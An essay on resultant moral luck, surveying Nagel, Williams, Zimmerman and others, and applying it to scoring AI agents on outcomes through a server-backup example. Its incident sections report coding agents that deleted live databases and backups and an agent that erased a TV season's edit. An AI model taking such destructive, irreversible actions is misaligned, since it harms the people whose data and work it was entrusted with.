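# Resultant moral luck and judging AI decisions by their results

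## What is resultant moral luck, and how does it arise when AI agents are scored on results?

Resultant moral luck is a problem in moral philosophy about judging people for results they did not control. In the standard example, two conscientious drivers forget to get their brakes checked, and both suffer brake failure. One meets nobody, while the other hits and kills a child. Both were equally careless, and neither controlled whether a child would be there, yet most people blame the second driver much more. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *Moral Luck*, describes a truck driver in this position who blames himself for the child's death, but would have reproached himself only slightly for the unchecked brakes if no child had appeared.

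AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, raise a practical version of the problem. Developers often train and rank them by the outcome of a task, which depends partly on chance. If the score reflects only the outcome, a reckless choice that happens to end well may score higher than a careful one that ends badly.

### Blame and control

Blaming the second driver more breaks a principle that most people accept on first hearing. *Moral Luck* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) calls it the Control Principle: we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. As a corollary, we ought not to assess two people differently if they differ only in ways that neither of them controlled.

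Ordinary excuses support the principle. We don't blame a woman who treads on your toes because somebody pushed her. Or suppose two careful drivers obey every rule of the road, and a dog runs out in front of one of them and is killed. The principle sensibly implies that this driver, who may feel awful, has done nothing worse than the other. But our judgments conflict with the principle in the case of the unchecked brakes. They also conflict with it in the case of murder, which the law commonly punishes more severely than an attempt that failed because the victim happened to trip and the bullet missed.

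Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "moral luck" in a 1976 paper, expecting it to sound like an oxymoron, and Nagel's essay began as a reply. Nagel speaks of moral luck when much of what a person did depended on things he could not control, yet we still judge him for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the condition that the judgment must be correct. This stricter definition is more useful because hardly anyone doubts that we make such judgments, and the dispute is over whether we are right to make them.

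Andrew Khoury makes the same distinction in *Moral Luck*, using two terms. Resultant luck is luck in how an action turns out once the agent has made its choice, and it is plainly common. Resultant *moral* luck exists only if such luck can change how much blame or praise someone deserves.

Nagel found four kinds of luck in our moral judgments:

- Resultant luck, as above. The two drivers with bad brakes differ in nothing else.
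- Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces. Khoury borrows a case of two judges, equally ready to take a bribe, only one of whom ever gets an offer.
- Constitutive luck is luck in the kind of person one is. A coward did not choose the genes and upbringing that made him one.
- Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what one does. Nagel treats it as the old problem of free will.

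Judging the drivers by their intentions instead of their results still leaves room for luck, because a person's intentions depend on his character and the situations he meets, and he fully controls neither. Nagel concluded that applying the Control Principle consistently leaves almost nothing to judge. Philosophers still disagree about whether to give up the principle or stop judging people for things they don't fully control. Scoring AI agents raises the narrower problem of resultant luck, which the rest of this report covers.

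### How an AI agent gets its score

An agent here is usually a language model that a developer has connected to tools. It reads a task, takes an action such as running a command or editing a file, reads the output, and acts again until the task is over. A run is one complete attempt, from first step to result. Researchers also call it a "trajectory", "rollout", "episode" or "trial".

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its actions. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a policy as a probability distribution over actions, so an agent may act differently when it meets the same situation again. It might make a backup in nine runs out of ten and skip it in the tenth. In an agent built on a language model, the model supplies these probabilities one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

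Reinforcement learning is one standard way to train an agent's policy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a loop in which the agent acts on its environment (here, the files, programs and websites it works with), the environment changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Training then makes actions more likely when high reward follows them and less likely when low reward does. The details of this procedure affect how much damage luck can do.

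Language-model agents often receive a single reward at the end of a run, though in principle a reward could follow every action. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a setup in which the reward is attached to the last token and everything before it gets zero. A single reward can also combine several measures. In *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance*, it is a weighted sum whose main part is a check that the agent completed the task, with other parts for things like following a style guide or using particular tools. An outcome score, by contrast, is a grade or training reward that depends only on the result of the run.

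Luck affects an agent's results through the environment. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines an environment as a stochastic system, in which the current state and the agent's action determine only the probabilities of what happens next. For example, the network may be slow, or another program may be writing to the same file. So an agent can make the same choice on the same evidence in two runs and get different results.

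Some variation between runs comes from the agent's choices rather than from resultant luck. If an agent makes a backup in one run and skips it in the next, it may be fair to score the two runs differently.

Scoring an AI agent on results parallels resultant moral luck, even though a reward is not blame and a language model need not be a moral agent. Some writers apply the Control Principle directly to AI. *Stoic Ethics for Artificial Agents* (2017) argues that we should not call an AI agent's behaviour morally wrong on the basis of factors outside its control. A weaker claim is enough here. If a score is meant to measure how well an agent chose, then two runs with the same choice on the same evidence should get the same score, which scoring by outcome does not guarantee.

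### The server and the backup

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to clean up a server by deleting files that nobody needs. The agent can make a backup first or skip it to save time. If it backs up first, it earns 8 points. If it skips the backup, it earns 10 points when nothing goes wrong, but there is a 2% chance that the clean-up destroys data the company wanted and the agent loses 1,000 points. Assume that the points match what each result is worth to the company, and that 2% is the best estimate anyone could make from what the agent can find out at the time.

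The expected value of a choice is its average score over a very large number of runs. For skipping the backup it is

0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−1,000) = 9.8 − 20 = −10.2

against 8 for backing up, so skipping is worse by about 18 points a run. This is not a close call. With a probability p of losing the data, skipping is worth 10 − 1,010p, which exceeds 8 only when p is below about 1 in 500. An agent with good evidence that the risk really was that small would be right to skip the backup. This agent has no such evidence.

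Backing up is also slightly risky. In about 1 case in 100, the backup overruns a deadline and the run earns 0, which lowers the average from 8 points to 7.92. Such a run is an example of a good decision with an unlucky result. The risk doesn't change which choice is better, so the calculations below use 8 points for simplicity.

Any run can be judged on both decision quality and outcome quality. Decision quality is how good the choice was, given the options, evidence and stakes at the time, so facts that emerge only later don't affect it. Outcome quality is how good the result turned out to be. The psychologists Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, describe this distinction as basic to all decision analysts. They quote an earlier writer, Edwards, who treats a decision as a bet to be judged by its stakes and odds.

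Crossing the two gives four cells:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** (back up first) | The backup finishes in time: 8 points, about 99 runs in 100 | Bad luck. The backup overruns the deadline: 0 points, about 1 run in 100 |
| **Bad decision** (skip the backup) | Good luck. The data survives: 10 points, 98 runs in 100 | The data is gone: −1,000 points, 2 runs in 100 |

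The drivers fit the same grid. The two with unchecked brakes belong in the lower row, one on each side, and the two careful drivers belong in the upper row, whatever the dog does.

Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, calls the lower left cell "dumb luck" and suspects that it is the worst of the four, since people in it convince themselves that they deserved their success and do not correct how they decide. In the server example, this cell also has the highest score. 98 times in 100, a run that skipped the backup scores higher than a run that made one, even though skipping it was the worse decision.

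Nagel accepts that we can assess a choice by what the person could have known, but he thinks another assessment has to wait for the result, because the result determines what the person has done. This is a serious position about blame. It has much less force when a developer is deciding which policy an agent should follow next time, because the next clean-up without a backup will carry the same 2% risk however the last one turned out.

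Real cases are messier than the example, though not very different in kind. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Because of a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified what was safe to delete. It was supposed to clean up only duplicates, but it erased the live site, including a database holding years of course data. Grigorev eventually recovered the data with help from his cloud provider's support staff.

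### Where people score agents on results

An outcome score has its most direct effect in training, where it changes what the agent will do next. *EnvRL* (2026), which proposes a method for learning from more of what happens during a run, describes reliance on outcome rewards as the prevailing practice. Its examples include GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares each of a model's answers with others sampled for the same prompt. The environment typically returns only a pass or a fail at the end of the run.

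Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare agents, mostly work the same way. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to building such tests, defines the "outcome" as the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide says it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took, because checks on exact steps tend to fail agents that find a valid approach the test's designers did not anticipate. This advice is sound, but a grader that checks only the final state would give full marks to a run that skipped the backup, so long as the data survived. Anthropic also suggests grading the record of the run in many coding tasks, which could reveal a missing backup.

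Results also affect how failures in real use are classified. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves the word "incident" for actual harm and calls a potential danger a "hazard". One entry in the monitor, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), concerns a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted a rental-management company's whole database and all the backups, causing a 30-hour outage. The entry's explanation, marked "AI generated", justifies the label "incident" partly on the ground that the harm was "realized, not just potential". If the same command had happened to miss the database, the event would have been a hazard at most.

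The EU AI Act has a similar test. Under *Article 73*, the duty to report a serious incident depends on what a malfunction leads to, directly or indirectly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a wider definition of an incident that includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

The harm from a deletion can depend on whether a copy survives, as a case that reached the press in October 2026 shows. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* is about the Swedish version of the competition show *The Challenge*. An agent with access to the production server reportedly deleted the finished season. The backup system had failed, so the makers had to cut the whole season again from raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor"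 rather than AI. Unlike Grigorev's data, the edited season was not recovered. Too little is public about what information either agent had to say that the two decisions were equally bad, but the difference in outcomes is poor evidence that one was worse.

### Luck and wrong measures

People who complain that a score is unfair to an agent may have either of two faults in mind. Luck makes the result differ between identical choices. A wrong measure puts the wrong value on a result, and does so every time that result occurs. It helps to write the score of a single run as a sum:

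score = true expected value of the choice + error in the measure + luck

The luck term averages to zero over all the ways a given choice could turn out. In the server example, the measure is right by assumption, so the middle term is zero and any difference between a run's score and the choice's expected score is luck. Skipping the backup has an expected score of −10.2. A run in which the data survives scores 10, which is 20.2 points higher because of good luck. A run in which the data is lost scores −1,000, which is 989.8 points lower because of bad luck. Weighted by their probabilities of 98% and 2%, the good and bad luck each come to about 19.8 points, so they cancel.

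If the grader instead checks only how much disk space the agent has freed, and never whether the data survived, skipping the backup earns 10 points in every run, including those where the company loses its records. The average is exactly 10 over any number of runs, compared with 8 for backing up. Luck no longer affects the score, but the grader still wrongly ranks skipping the backup above making one.

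Wrong measures are common, and they can score an agent too high or too low. Nolan cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI coding solutions that passed a prominent industry test. This isn't luck, since the same code would presumably pass the same test again. In the other direction, Anthropic reports that METR had misconfigured several tasks in one of its own benchmarks. The instructions were to reach a stated threshold, but the grader required agents to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them.

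A benchmark can use a wrong measure and also leave results partly to chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. A researcher at the company then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". Some tasks also involved randomness that made their results impossible to reproduce exactly, so chance could decide whether correct work passed. With the bugs fixed and the agent running in a less restrictive set-up, the score rose to 95%.

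Repeating the same choice helps tell the two faults apart. Anthropic mentions a kind of problem found in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, where a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the grader looks in only one place. An agent that saves the script elsewhere fails through no fault of its own. The fault is in the measure rather than bad luck, because saving the script in the same place would fail every time. By contrast, the backup that overran its deadline would almost certainly have finished in time on a second attempt.

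## Does a bad result make a choice wrong, or the agent more to blame?

An agent that made a backup seems to have chosen well, even if the backup then overran its deadline. But some philosophers hold that the right action is whichever one would in fact have turned out best, so an action can be wrong because of facts nobody could have known. Even if a bad result cannot make a choice wrong, it might make the person who chose more blameworthy. This is a separate dispute, because one can think that the two drivers with unchecked brakes acted equally wrongly and still blame one of them more.

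### Is the right action the one that turns out best?

Suppose you are driving home in the middle of the night and come to a junction where you rarely see another car. If you speed through, you may get home in time to send an email that saves many people a lot of money. There is a small chance that another car is coming and you won't see it, in which case the crash would probably kill someone. The road is in fact empty, but you have no way of knowing this. Is it permissible to speed through?

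Mason (2013) opens *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* with this case to separate two views. Objectivists say the right action is the one that would actually have the best consequences. Prospectivists say it is the one that would be rational to choose given the unavoidable limits on what the agent knows, usually the one with the highest expected value. The fact that the road was empty therefore matters a great deal to an objectivist, while a prospectivist considers it irrelevant because the driver couldn't know about it.

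Much of the recent debate centers on a medical case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve it but won't cure it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure John completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Jackson thinks it is clear that she should prescribe drug A, and almost everyone who has written about the case agrees.

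Littlejohn, in *Living with Uncertainty*, a review of a book of the same name by the prospectivist Michael Zimmerman, puts numbers on a version of the case. Partial relief is worth 40, a full cure 50, and death −100. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, the expected value of prescribing either one is

0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25

against 40 for drug A. On these numbers Jill would have to be more than 93% sure that B was the cure before prescribing it became the better choice.

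The case is awkward for objectivists because drug A is certain not to be the best. If Jill wanted to maximise her chance of doing what objectivists call right, she would gamble with John's life by prescribing B, since B has an even chance of being right and A has none. In a simpler case, where all the evidence pointed to B but it killed John, objectivists would say Jill did the wrong thing but nobody could fault her for trying to do what was best. They can't excuse her prescribing A in the same way, because she never thought A was best.

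Derek Parfit's miners case has the same structure. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, and we don't know which. Floodwater is coming, and we have enough sandbags to block only one shaft.

| | Miners are in shaft A | Miners are in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
| **Block shaft A** | All ten live | All ten die |
| **Block shaft B** | All ten die | All ten live |
| **Block neither** | One dies | One dies |

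If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one shaft leads to five deaths on average, and blocking neither leads to one. So it seems we ought to block neither. But it also seems that if the miners are in A we ought to block A, and if they are in B we ought to block B. Since they must be in one or the other, it appears to follow that we ought to block one of the shafts, which contradicts the first verdict. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane found this troubling enough to give up a basic rule of logic, the one that lets us infer "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P".

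Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, proposes a much less drastic solution, which is to deny that we ought to block A if the miners are there. Suppose we block A and later find that they were in it. Even once we know this, it is natural to say that we exposed ten people to an irresponsible risk and should not have done so. It would certainly have been best if someone had blocked A, just as it would be best if there were no cancer, but this judgment about what would be good to happen does not settle what anyone ought to have done.

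I find it hard to fault this reading of the miners.

 

Andrić admits, though, that other cases support the opposite view. Oedipus killed a man and married a woman with no reason to think that they were his parents. When he learned the facts, he concluded that he had acted wrongly all along, and many readers agree. Andrić does not resolve this tension.

He also offers an argument from blame. If we saved all ten miners by luck, we ought to feel guilty, and bystanders should blame us. But nobody deserves blame for doing what they ought to do, so we ought not to have acted as we did. The second premise is the weak point, as Andrić recognises, because an objectivist can say that the lucky rescuers did the right thing and still deserve blame for how they went about it.

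### What objectivists say in reply

Some objectivists keep their view unchanged. Fred Feldman, whom Mason calls hard-headed, describes a case like Jill's and insists that the doctor ought to prescribe whichever drug would in fact be best. Peter Graham's subtler answer is that wrongness comes in degrees. Prescribing drug A is a minor wrong and killing John is a grave one, so a conscientious doctor knowingly commits the minor wrong to avoid a serious risk of the grave one. An objectivist can therefore give Jill the same advice as everyone else.

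Richard Yetter Chappell, in *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), doubts that avoiding wrongdoing can be a conscientious person's ultimate aim. Someone with no good options left can do very little wrong. So a person with that ultimate aim would have a reason to welcome losing the power to help others, which no conscientious person would welcome.

Graham also has an argument from advice. Suppose I have promised Kenneth that I will turn on a light at 6 p.m., and all my evidence indicates that it is not yet 6. You know that it is, and you tell me that I am obliged to turn on the light. What you say seems true, yet nothing in my evidence supports it, so my obligation must depend on the facts. Mason replies that you are summarising your own evidence. If a colleague told Jill that she ought to prescribe B, she would ask for the colleague's evidence, not answer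 that the claim was false given what she knew. Littlejohn is less satisfied with this reply, because the colleague seems to be disagreeing with Jill, not just reporting what different evidence supports. But Chappell points out that we talk in the same way to people when we know only a little more than they do. A half-informed bystander will tell Jill that she "ought" to choose the drug with the higher expected value on the bystander's evidence, even if it isn't the best drug. So the way we advise one another doesn't favour objectivism in particular.

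Prospectivism has its own problem, which Littlejohn illustrates with a case. A doctor can give a drug worth 40 or gamble on one of two others, one worth 80 and the other −200. Her old statistics professor will tell her which one is worth 80 if she solves a puzzle. If she gets it wrong, he will toss a mental coin to decide whether to tell her the truth. In the puzzle, Alphatown makes 40% of a firm's widgets, and 3% of those are defective. Betaville makes the other 60%, and 6% of those are defective. The doctor must work out the chance that a defective widget came from Betaville. She answers 75%, and he names a drug.

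Her answer is correct, since 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.036, which is 75% of the 0.048 total. Her evidence therefore establishes that the drug he named is the cure, so giving it is the best choice in prospect. But if she is bad at arithmetic and knows it, she should surely choose the safe option. On Littlejohn's numbers, the gamble is worthwhile only if she is more than about 71% sure of her sum. Counting her confidence as part of her evidence would imply that an overconfident doctor ought to gamble simply because she is overconfident.

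Holly Smith has raised a similar objection, and in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* she argues that Zimmerman's main case for prospectivism fails. Mason concedes that examples like Jackson's can be built against prospectivism too. She defends a moderate version, in which rightness depends on what a reasonable person would believe, someone who estimates probabilities well enough but not perfectly. She argues that the danger to John is itself a reason against prescribing B, so a ranking of Jill's options that ignored the danger would leave out something that matters morally. Mason's standard is close to what decision quality means for an AI agent. In the server example, the perfect reasoner and the reasonable one do not differ, because 2% is by assumption the best estimate anyone could make.

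Chappell suspects that the two camps hardly disagree. What ultimately matters is how things actually go, and the way to pursue good results is to choose well on the evidence. If that is right, the dispute makes little difference to how anyone should train an agent, since both Graham and Mason want Jill to prescribe drug A next time. Finding out which drug cures is still useful. Mason imagines Jill learning afterwards that a patient's blood type determines which drug cures, and saying that B would have been the right thing to prescribe. This knowledge helps her treat her next patient better, but it doesn't show that she should have gambled.

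### Gauguin and the lorry driver

Even if the result cannot make Jill's choice wrong, it may affect what people can fairly think of her afterwards. Bernard Williams explored this through the example of a painter, modelled loosely on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he will be any good. As Lang (2018) explains in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, Williams claimed that Gauguin has a basis for thinking that what he did was justified if he succeeds, but not if he fails. His family can still complain even if he succeeds. Gauguin shares ordinary moral concerns and knows that he is taking a moral risk.

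Williams distinguished two ways Gauguin's project could fail. If Gauguin is shipwrecked on the way, he lacks a justification, but nothing has shown that he was wrong to go. If he reaches Tahiti, paints, and turns out to have too little talent, that proves him wrong. This distinction makes Gauguin a weaker example of resultant moral luck than he first appears. The shipwreck most resembles a child stepping into the road, but Williams treats it as the less damaging failure. A lack of talent is more like the hidden fact about which drug cures John, because it was already there when Gauguin made his choice.

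It is also hard to say what would justify Gauguin. If the value of his paintings justified him, the cause of failure shouldn't matter, and Williams denied that great art simply outweighs moral duty. Lang objects that if Gauguin's fulfilment in his work justified him, a bad painter who loved painting would be justified too, and luck would play no part. Williams later accepted that morality, as Kant understood it, has the Control Principle built in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that morality in this sense is therefore not the supreme value, and that we should care more about the wider question of how to live. This conclusion does not imply that luck changes how much blame anyone deserves.

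Williams's other well-known case is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Sussman (2014) stresses in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* that we expect something like self-reproach from the driver even if he was sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. A bystander can be just as sorry that the child died, but only the driver can wish that he himself had acted differently. He may also want to make amends in a way that would be strange from a bystander.

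Agent-regret, which is easily confused with guilt, concerns harm that a person caused without being morally responsible for it. We can therefore think the driver's feeling is entirely fitting without blaming him at all. Nagel agrees that the faultless driver's accident is not a case of bad moral luck. The problem arises only when the driver has some fault that the result could magnify, such as failing to check his brakes.

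### Nagel's argument that almost nothing is left to judge

For cases with some fault, Nagel suggests that blame is roughly the product of how bad the person's intention or negligence was and how serious the outcome was. This captures the pattern of ordinary judgments, but taken literally it would mean no blame when the outcome is harmless, and Nagel himself thinks the driver who hits nobody should reproach himself slightly.

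Nagel thinks that blaming people more for worse results is a real moral judgment and not a passing reaction to the news, because we can state the verdict for each result beforehand. He gives the example of a parent who realizes he has left the bath running with the baby in it. Running up the stairs, the parent already knows that if the baby has drowned he has done something awful, and that if it has not he has merely been careless. This is a good reply to the charge that such blame is mere emotion, though people can also hold a mistaken principle steadily and in advance.

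Nagel also sees the appeal of the opposite view. Once we set aside what the drivers could not control, it seems irrational to blame them differently. But judging intentions instead of results does not remove luck, since intentions also depend partly on it. Khoury considers judging character instead, which a corrupt judge has whether or not anyone offers him a bribe, but character is also partly a matter of luck, and even an act of will has causes outside the person. Nagel writes that the area of genuine agency finally shrinks "to an extensionless point". He does not think this consequence is enough to show that the Control Principle is false. He argues that, at each step, seeing that the person lacked control persuades us that blame is out of place, so the principle is not just a theory that we fitted to a few clear cases and then found to give absurd results elsewhere. He compares this to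 scepticism about knowledge, which also arises from standards we ordinarily accept.

### Three ways to explain the difference away

Most critics of resultant moral luck try both to show that we can keep the Control Principle, at least for results, and to explain why the two drivers still seem so different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several of these attempts.

Norvin Richards, Brian Rosebury and Judith Jarvis Thomson, among others, give what is known as the epistemic argument. We can rarely see exactly what someone intended, or how committed he was to doing it. Success is some evidence of commitment. A man who carries out a murder probably had a complete plan and meant to go through with it, whereas a man whose attempt fails may have been half-hearted. So we judge them differently because we know different things about them. If we knew that their intentions and commitment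 were identical, we would no longer want to do so.

This explains a good deal about real life, where two cases seldom match exactly. It also predicts that the difference should shrink when people compare matched cases side by side, which is roughly what Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery found. But it cannot stop Nagel's regress. Perhaps we can treat someone's actions as evidence of what he would have done in other circumstances, but it is hard to see what his character would be evidence of.

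Zimmerman, who also defends prospectivism, distinguishes the scope of someone's responsibility from its degree. Scope is the set of things they are responsible for, and degree is how blameworthy they are. Only the driver who kills a child is responsible for a death, so the two drivers' responsibility differs in scope. They are equally blameworthy because they were equally careless. People who say that the driver who killed the child has "more to answer for" are right about scope, but they easily go on to conclude that he is also more blameworthy.

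The distinction is useful, and one can accept it without following Zimmerman in applying it to the other kinds of luck. Suppose George shoots Henry for insulting him, while Georg doesn't shoot Henrik only because Georg is deaf and never heard Henrik's insults. If Georg would have freely fired had he heard them, Zimmerman considers him just as blameworthy as George, even though there is nothing he is responsible *for*. Khoury observes that this view makes nearly all of us both maximally blameworthy and maximally praiseworthy, since each of us would have done almost anything in some circumstances. Others doubt that there is always a fact about what someone would freely have done.

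Susan Wolf argues that if the driver who killed a child felt no worse than the driver who only risked killing one, we would think something was wrong with him. She says he would lack a "nameless virtue", the readiness to take responsibility for the effects of one's actions, including those one isn't to blame for. Like generosity, this virtue involves giving more than justice requires. Her explanation is that we expect more of the driver who killed, and this leads us to think, wrongly, that he is more to blame.

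Darren Domsky objects that this leaves out part of what needs explaining. We want the unlucky driver to blame himself more, but we also judge that he is more blameworthy, and explaining the feelings we expect from him doesn't remove that judgment. Michael Moore goes further and asks what reason is left to deny that the driver deserves more blame if it is appropriate for him to blame himself more.

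Moore's objection is strong if the driver should feel guilt, but much weaker if he should feel agent-regret and a wish to make amends, because Williams's example of the lorry driver shows that those can be appropriate without fault. Domsky's objection is harder to answer with Wolf's account alone. A critic of moral luck probably has to combine that account with the epistemic argument, and explain the judgment of greater blame partly by what we infer about the driver's carelessness and partly by what we expect of him afterwards.

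David Enoch argues more directly against resultant moral luck. He considers a basketball coach who must decide which player takes the last shot of a tied game. We can assess how sensible her choice was given the probabilities, and that assessment stays the same whether or not the shot goes in. So resultant luck doesn't affect at least one familiar kind of evaluation. Enoch adds that we have a reason to want moral evaluation to work the same way, because how well people chose is a better guide to what they will do next than how things turned out.

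Matt Talbert considers two assassins who shoot the same victim. In one version, either bullet would have been enough to kill, and in the other it took both. Theories of causation disagree about whether each assassin contributed more to the death in the first version or the second. But it would be strange to change our view of how blameworthy they are after reading a persuasive paper about causation. Talbert concludes that if the size of a person's causal contribution doesn't affect his blameworthiness, the outcome doesn't either.

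### The case for resultant moral luck

Moore begins with our judgments. We resent people who cause harm more than those who merely risk it, and we feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy.

Moore also denies that this conflicts with anything we believe about luck. Suppose two gunmen fire in the same way from the same distance, and one hits his target while a freak gust of wind deflects the other's bullet. We would not ordinarily call the gunman who hit lucky, and we would say he was in control of what he did, although he did not control the wind. Moore thinks morality should be immune to luck only in the sense of freakish events. Defenders of the Control Principle can accept that freakishness matters and reply that lack of control matters too. They can also ask exactly how results add to blame, which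 Moore's side has found difficult to explain.

Robert Hartman opens *The Problem of Moral Luck* with the two drivers and the two corrupt judges, but he also gives an argument for resultant moral luck that does not rest on such reactions. In his example, three people have the same plan to commit murder and one chance each to pull the trigger. Sneezy sneezes and never fires. Off-Target fires, but a bird intercepts the bullet. Bulls-Eye fires and kills. Hartman assumes that Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target, although only a sneeze separates them. Since Off-Target and Bulls-Eye are alike in the same respects and differ only because of the bird, he concludes by analogy that Off-Target is less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye, and so resultant moral luck exists.

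The argument challenges the common view that accepts circumstantial moral luck but rejects resultant moral luck. Eduardo Rivera-López replies that we should accept moral luck only where we could not hold people responsible at all without it, and that this is true of the situations people actually faced but not of their results. Hartman thinks this begs the question. A simpler reply is to deny the argument's first step and say that Sneezy and Off-Target are equally blameworthy, which is plausible when someone has already aimed a gun with intent to kill. Circumstances do seem to matter in other cases. An ordinary German who collaborated with the Nazis may well deserve more blame than someone who left for Argentina in 1929 and would have collaborated had he stayed. But their lives diverged for years, which is not much like the difference between a bullet that hits its target and one that hits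 a bird.

Michael Otsuka proposes a compromise in which luck can affect how blameworthy the reckless driver is, but not the careful driver. He holds that people are blameworthy only if they could have avoided blame entirely. So the careful driver who hits a dog is blameless, while the reckless driver, who could have driven safely, is more blameworthy if his gamble goes badly. This view fits many people's reactions, but it does not quite explain why a person who accepted a certain risk should answer for more than that risk. Zimmerman would say that killing the dog widens only the scope of the reckless driver's responsibility.

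The critics seem to have the stronger case on resultant luck in particular. They can explain most of the reactions that Moore relies on, and Hartman's analogy is weakest at the point his argument most depends on. They have not refuted Nagel, because they still have to say why luck in results should be excluded when luck in character is not.

### Is luck the same as lack of control?

Nearly everyone in this debate understands luck as a lack of control. Hales (2019), in *Moral Luck and Control*, argues that either this view is mistaken or moral luck does not exist. Philosophers explain control either as a high rate of success at doing what one intends or as the power to cause an event. Causes make their effects more likely, so on both accounts more control means less chance. If moral luck were a lack of control, every case of it would have to combine low control with a large element of chance,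 but Hales claims that some cases don't.

One of his examples from outside morality is the baseball player Joe DiMaggio, who hit safely in 56 consecutive games in 1941. DiMaggio was a superb hitter, but he said that you have to be lucky to keep a streak going. Two mathematicians, Samuel Arbesman and Steven Strogatz, simulated the history of baseball 10,000 times under each of five models. The chance that some player would have a streak that long was between 20% and 50%, depending on the model, and DiMaggio was barely among the 50 players most likely to hold the record. So the streak combined great skill with great luck. A defender of the usual definition might answer that DiMaggio had plenty of control over a single turn at bat but very little over a 56-game streak.

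Khoury raises a different doubt by imagining a student who agrees that the two careless drivers are equally blameworthy, but only because they have the same careless character. The student is not moved by the Control Principle, yet he feels the same conflict between his principles and his everyday judgments. Khoury thinks the student is facing the problem of moral luck. If so, the problem cannot be only about control.

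These doubts matter more for theories of blame than for scoring. However luck is defined, if two runs contain the same choice on the same evidence but end differently, something that happened after the choice must have caused the difference.

### When the agent is an AI system

Nagel notes that to blame someone is to judge *him*, not just to think it bad that he acted or that he exists. It is unclear whether any AI system is a fit target for this kind of judgment. If none is, the question is whether the people who developed or deployed the system are to blame.

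Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the makers of a machine that learns cannot be morally responsible for what it does, because they cannot in principle predict how it will behave. But being at fault doesn't require that much foresight. Jill can't predict which drug will kill John, but we would still blame her for prescribing B, because she knew enough about the risk. Similarly, a developer who knows that an agent often skips backups before clean-ups, and that 1 in 50 of those clean-ups destroys data, knows enough to be at fault for releasing it without a safeguard.

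Blame is harder to judge when nobody foresaw the harm. According to Littlejohn, Zimmerman holds that people who act out of ignorance are blameworthy only if they are to blame for their ignorance, and that they are to blame for it only if it results from something they did while believing it was wrong. A developer who sincerely thought testing was unnecessary would then escape blame. Under Mason's stricter standard, releasing the agent untested was wrong if a reasonable developer would have tested it and found the risk, whatever this developer believed.

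Developers and deployers are also subject to resultant luck. Suppose two companies give the same agent the same access to their servers, and neither requires a backup. One loses its records and the other doesn't. The companies are in the same position as the two drivers. On Zimmerman's view they are equally blameworthy. On Otsuka's view the company that lost its records may be more blameworthy, because both chose to run a risk they could have avoided.

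Luck plays a smaller part for the developer than for a single company, however. A company that runs one clean-up without a backup will most likely lose nothing, but a developer whose agent runs 10,000 of them should expect about 200 to destroy data. The developer can hardly call it bad luck that some customers lost data, though luck may have determined which ones.

Someone also has to put things right, and this need not depend on who is to blame. Zimmerman thinks we have a right that others not impose risks on us, rather than a right that they not harm us. Littlejohn points out that this seems to imply that a deployer who had no reason to suspect a risk owes nothing to the people whose data the agent destroyed. But a company with Wolf's nameless virtue would restore what it could and compensate its customers, much as the lorry driver would want to do something for the child's family, and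 it could do so without admitting fault.

The epistemic argument depends on the fact that we can see little of a person's intentions and can't send a driver out again on the same evening to see what else might have happened. But a developer can often do something like this with a language model, by restoring a copy of the server and restarting the same model from the same point.

Suppose that the developer runs the agent from the server example 1,000 times, and that it skips the backup in 900 runs. The data will be lost in about 18 of these and survive in the other 882 or so. In all 900, the same model made the same bad choice on the same evidence, and the developer can compare the runs side by side. It would be very odd to conclude that the model chose badly in 18 runs and well in 882.

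Reruns can also help answer questions about models that have no clear answer for people. Critics of Zimmerman doubt that there is always a fact about what Georg would have done if he had heard the insults. A developer can change a model's situation, rerun it, and count how often the model acts in each way. These counts measure the tendency that Enoch thinks we should care about, though they don't show that the model acts freely or deserves anything. They also predict how the next clean-up will go far better than the result of the last one does.

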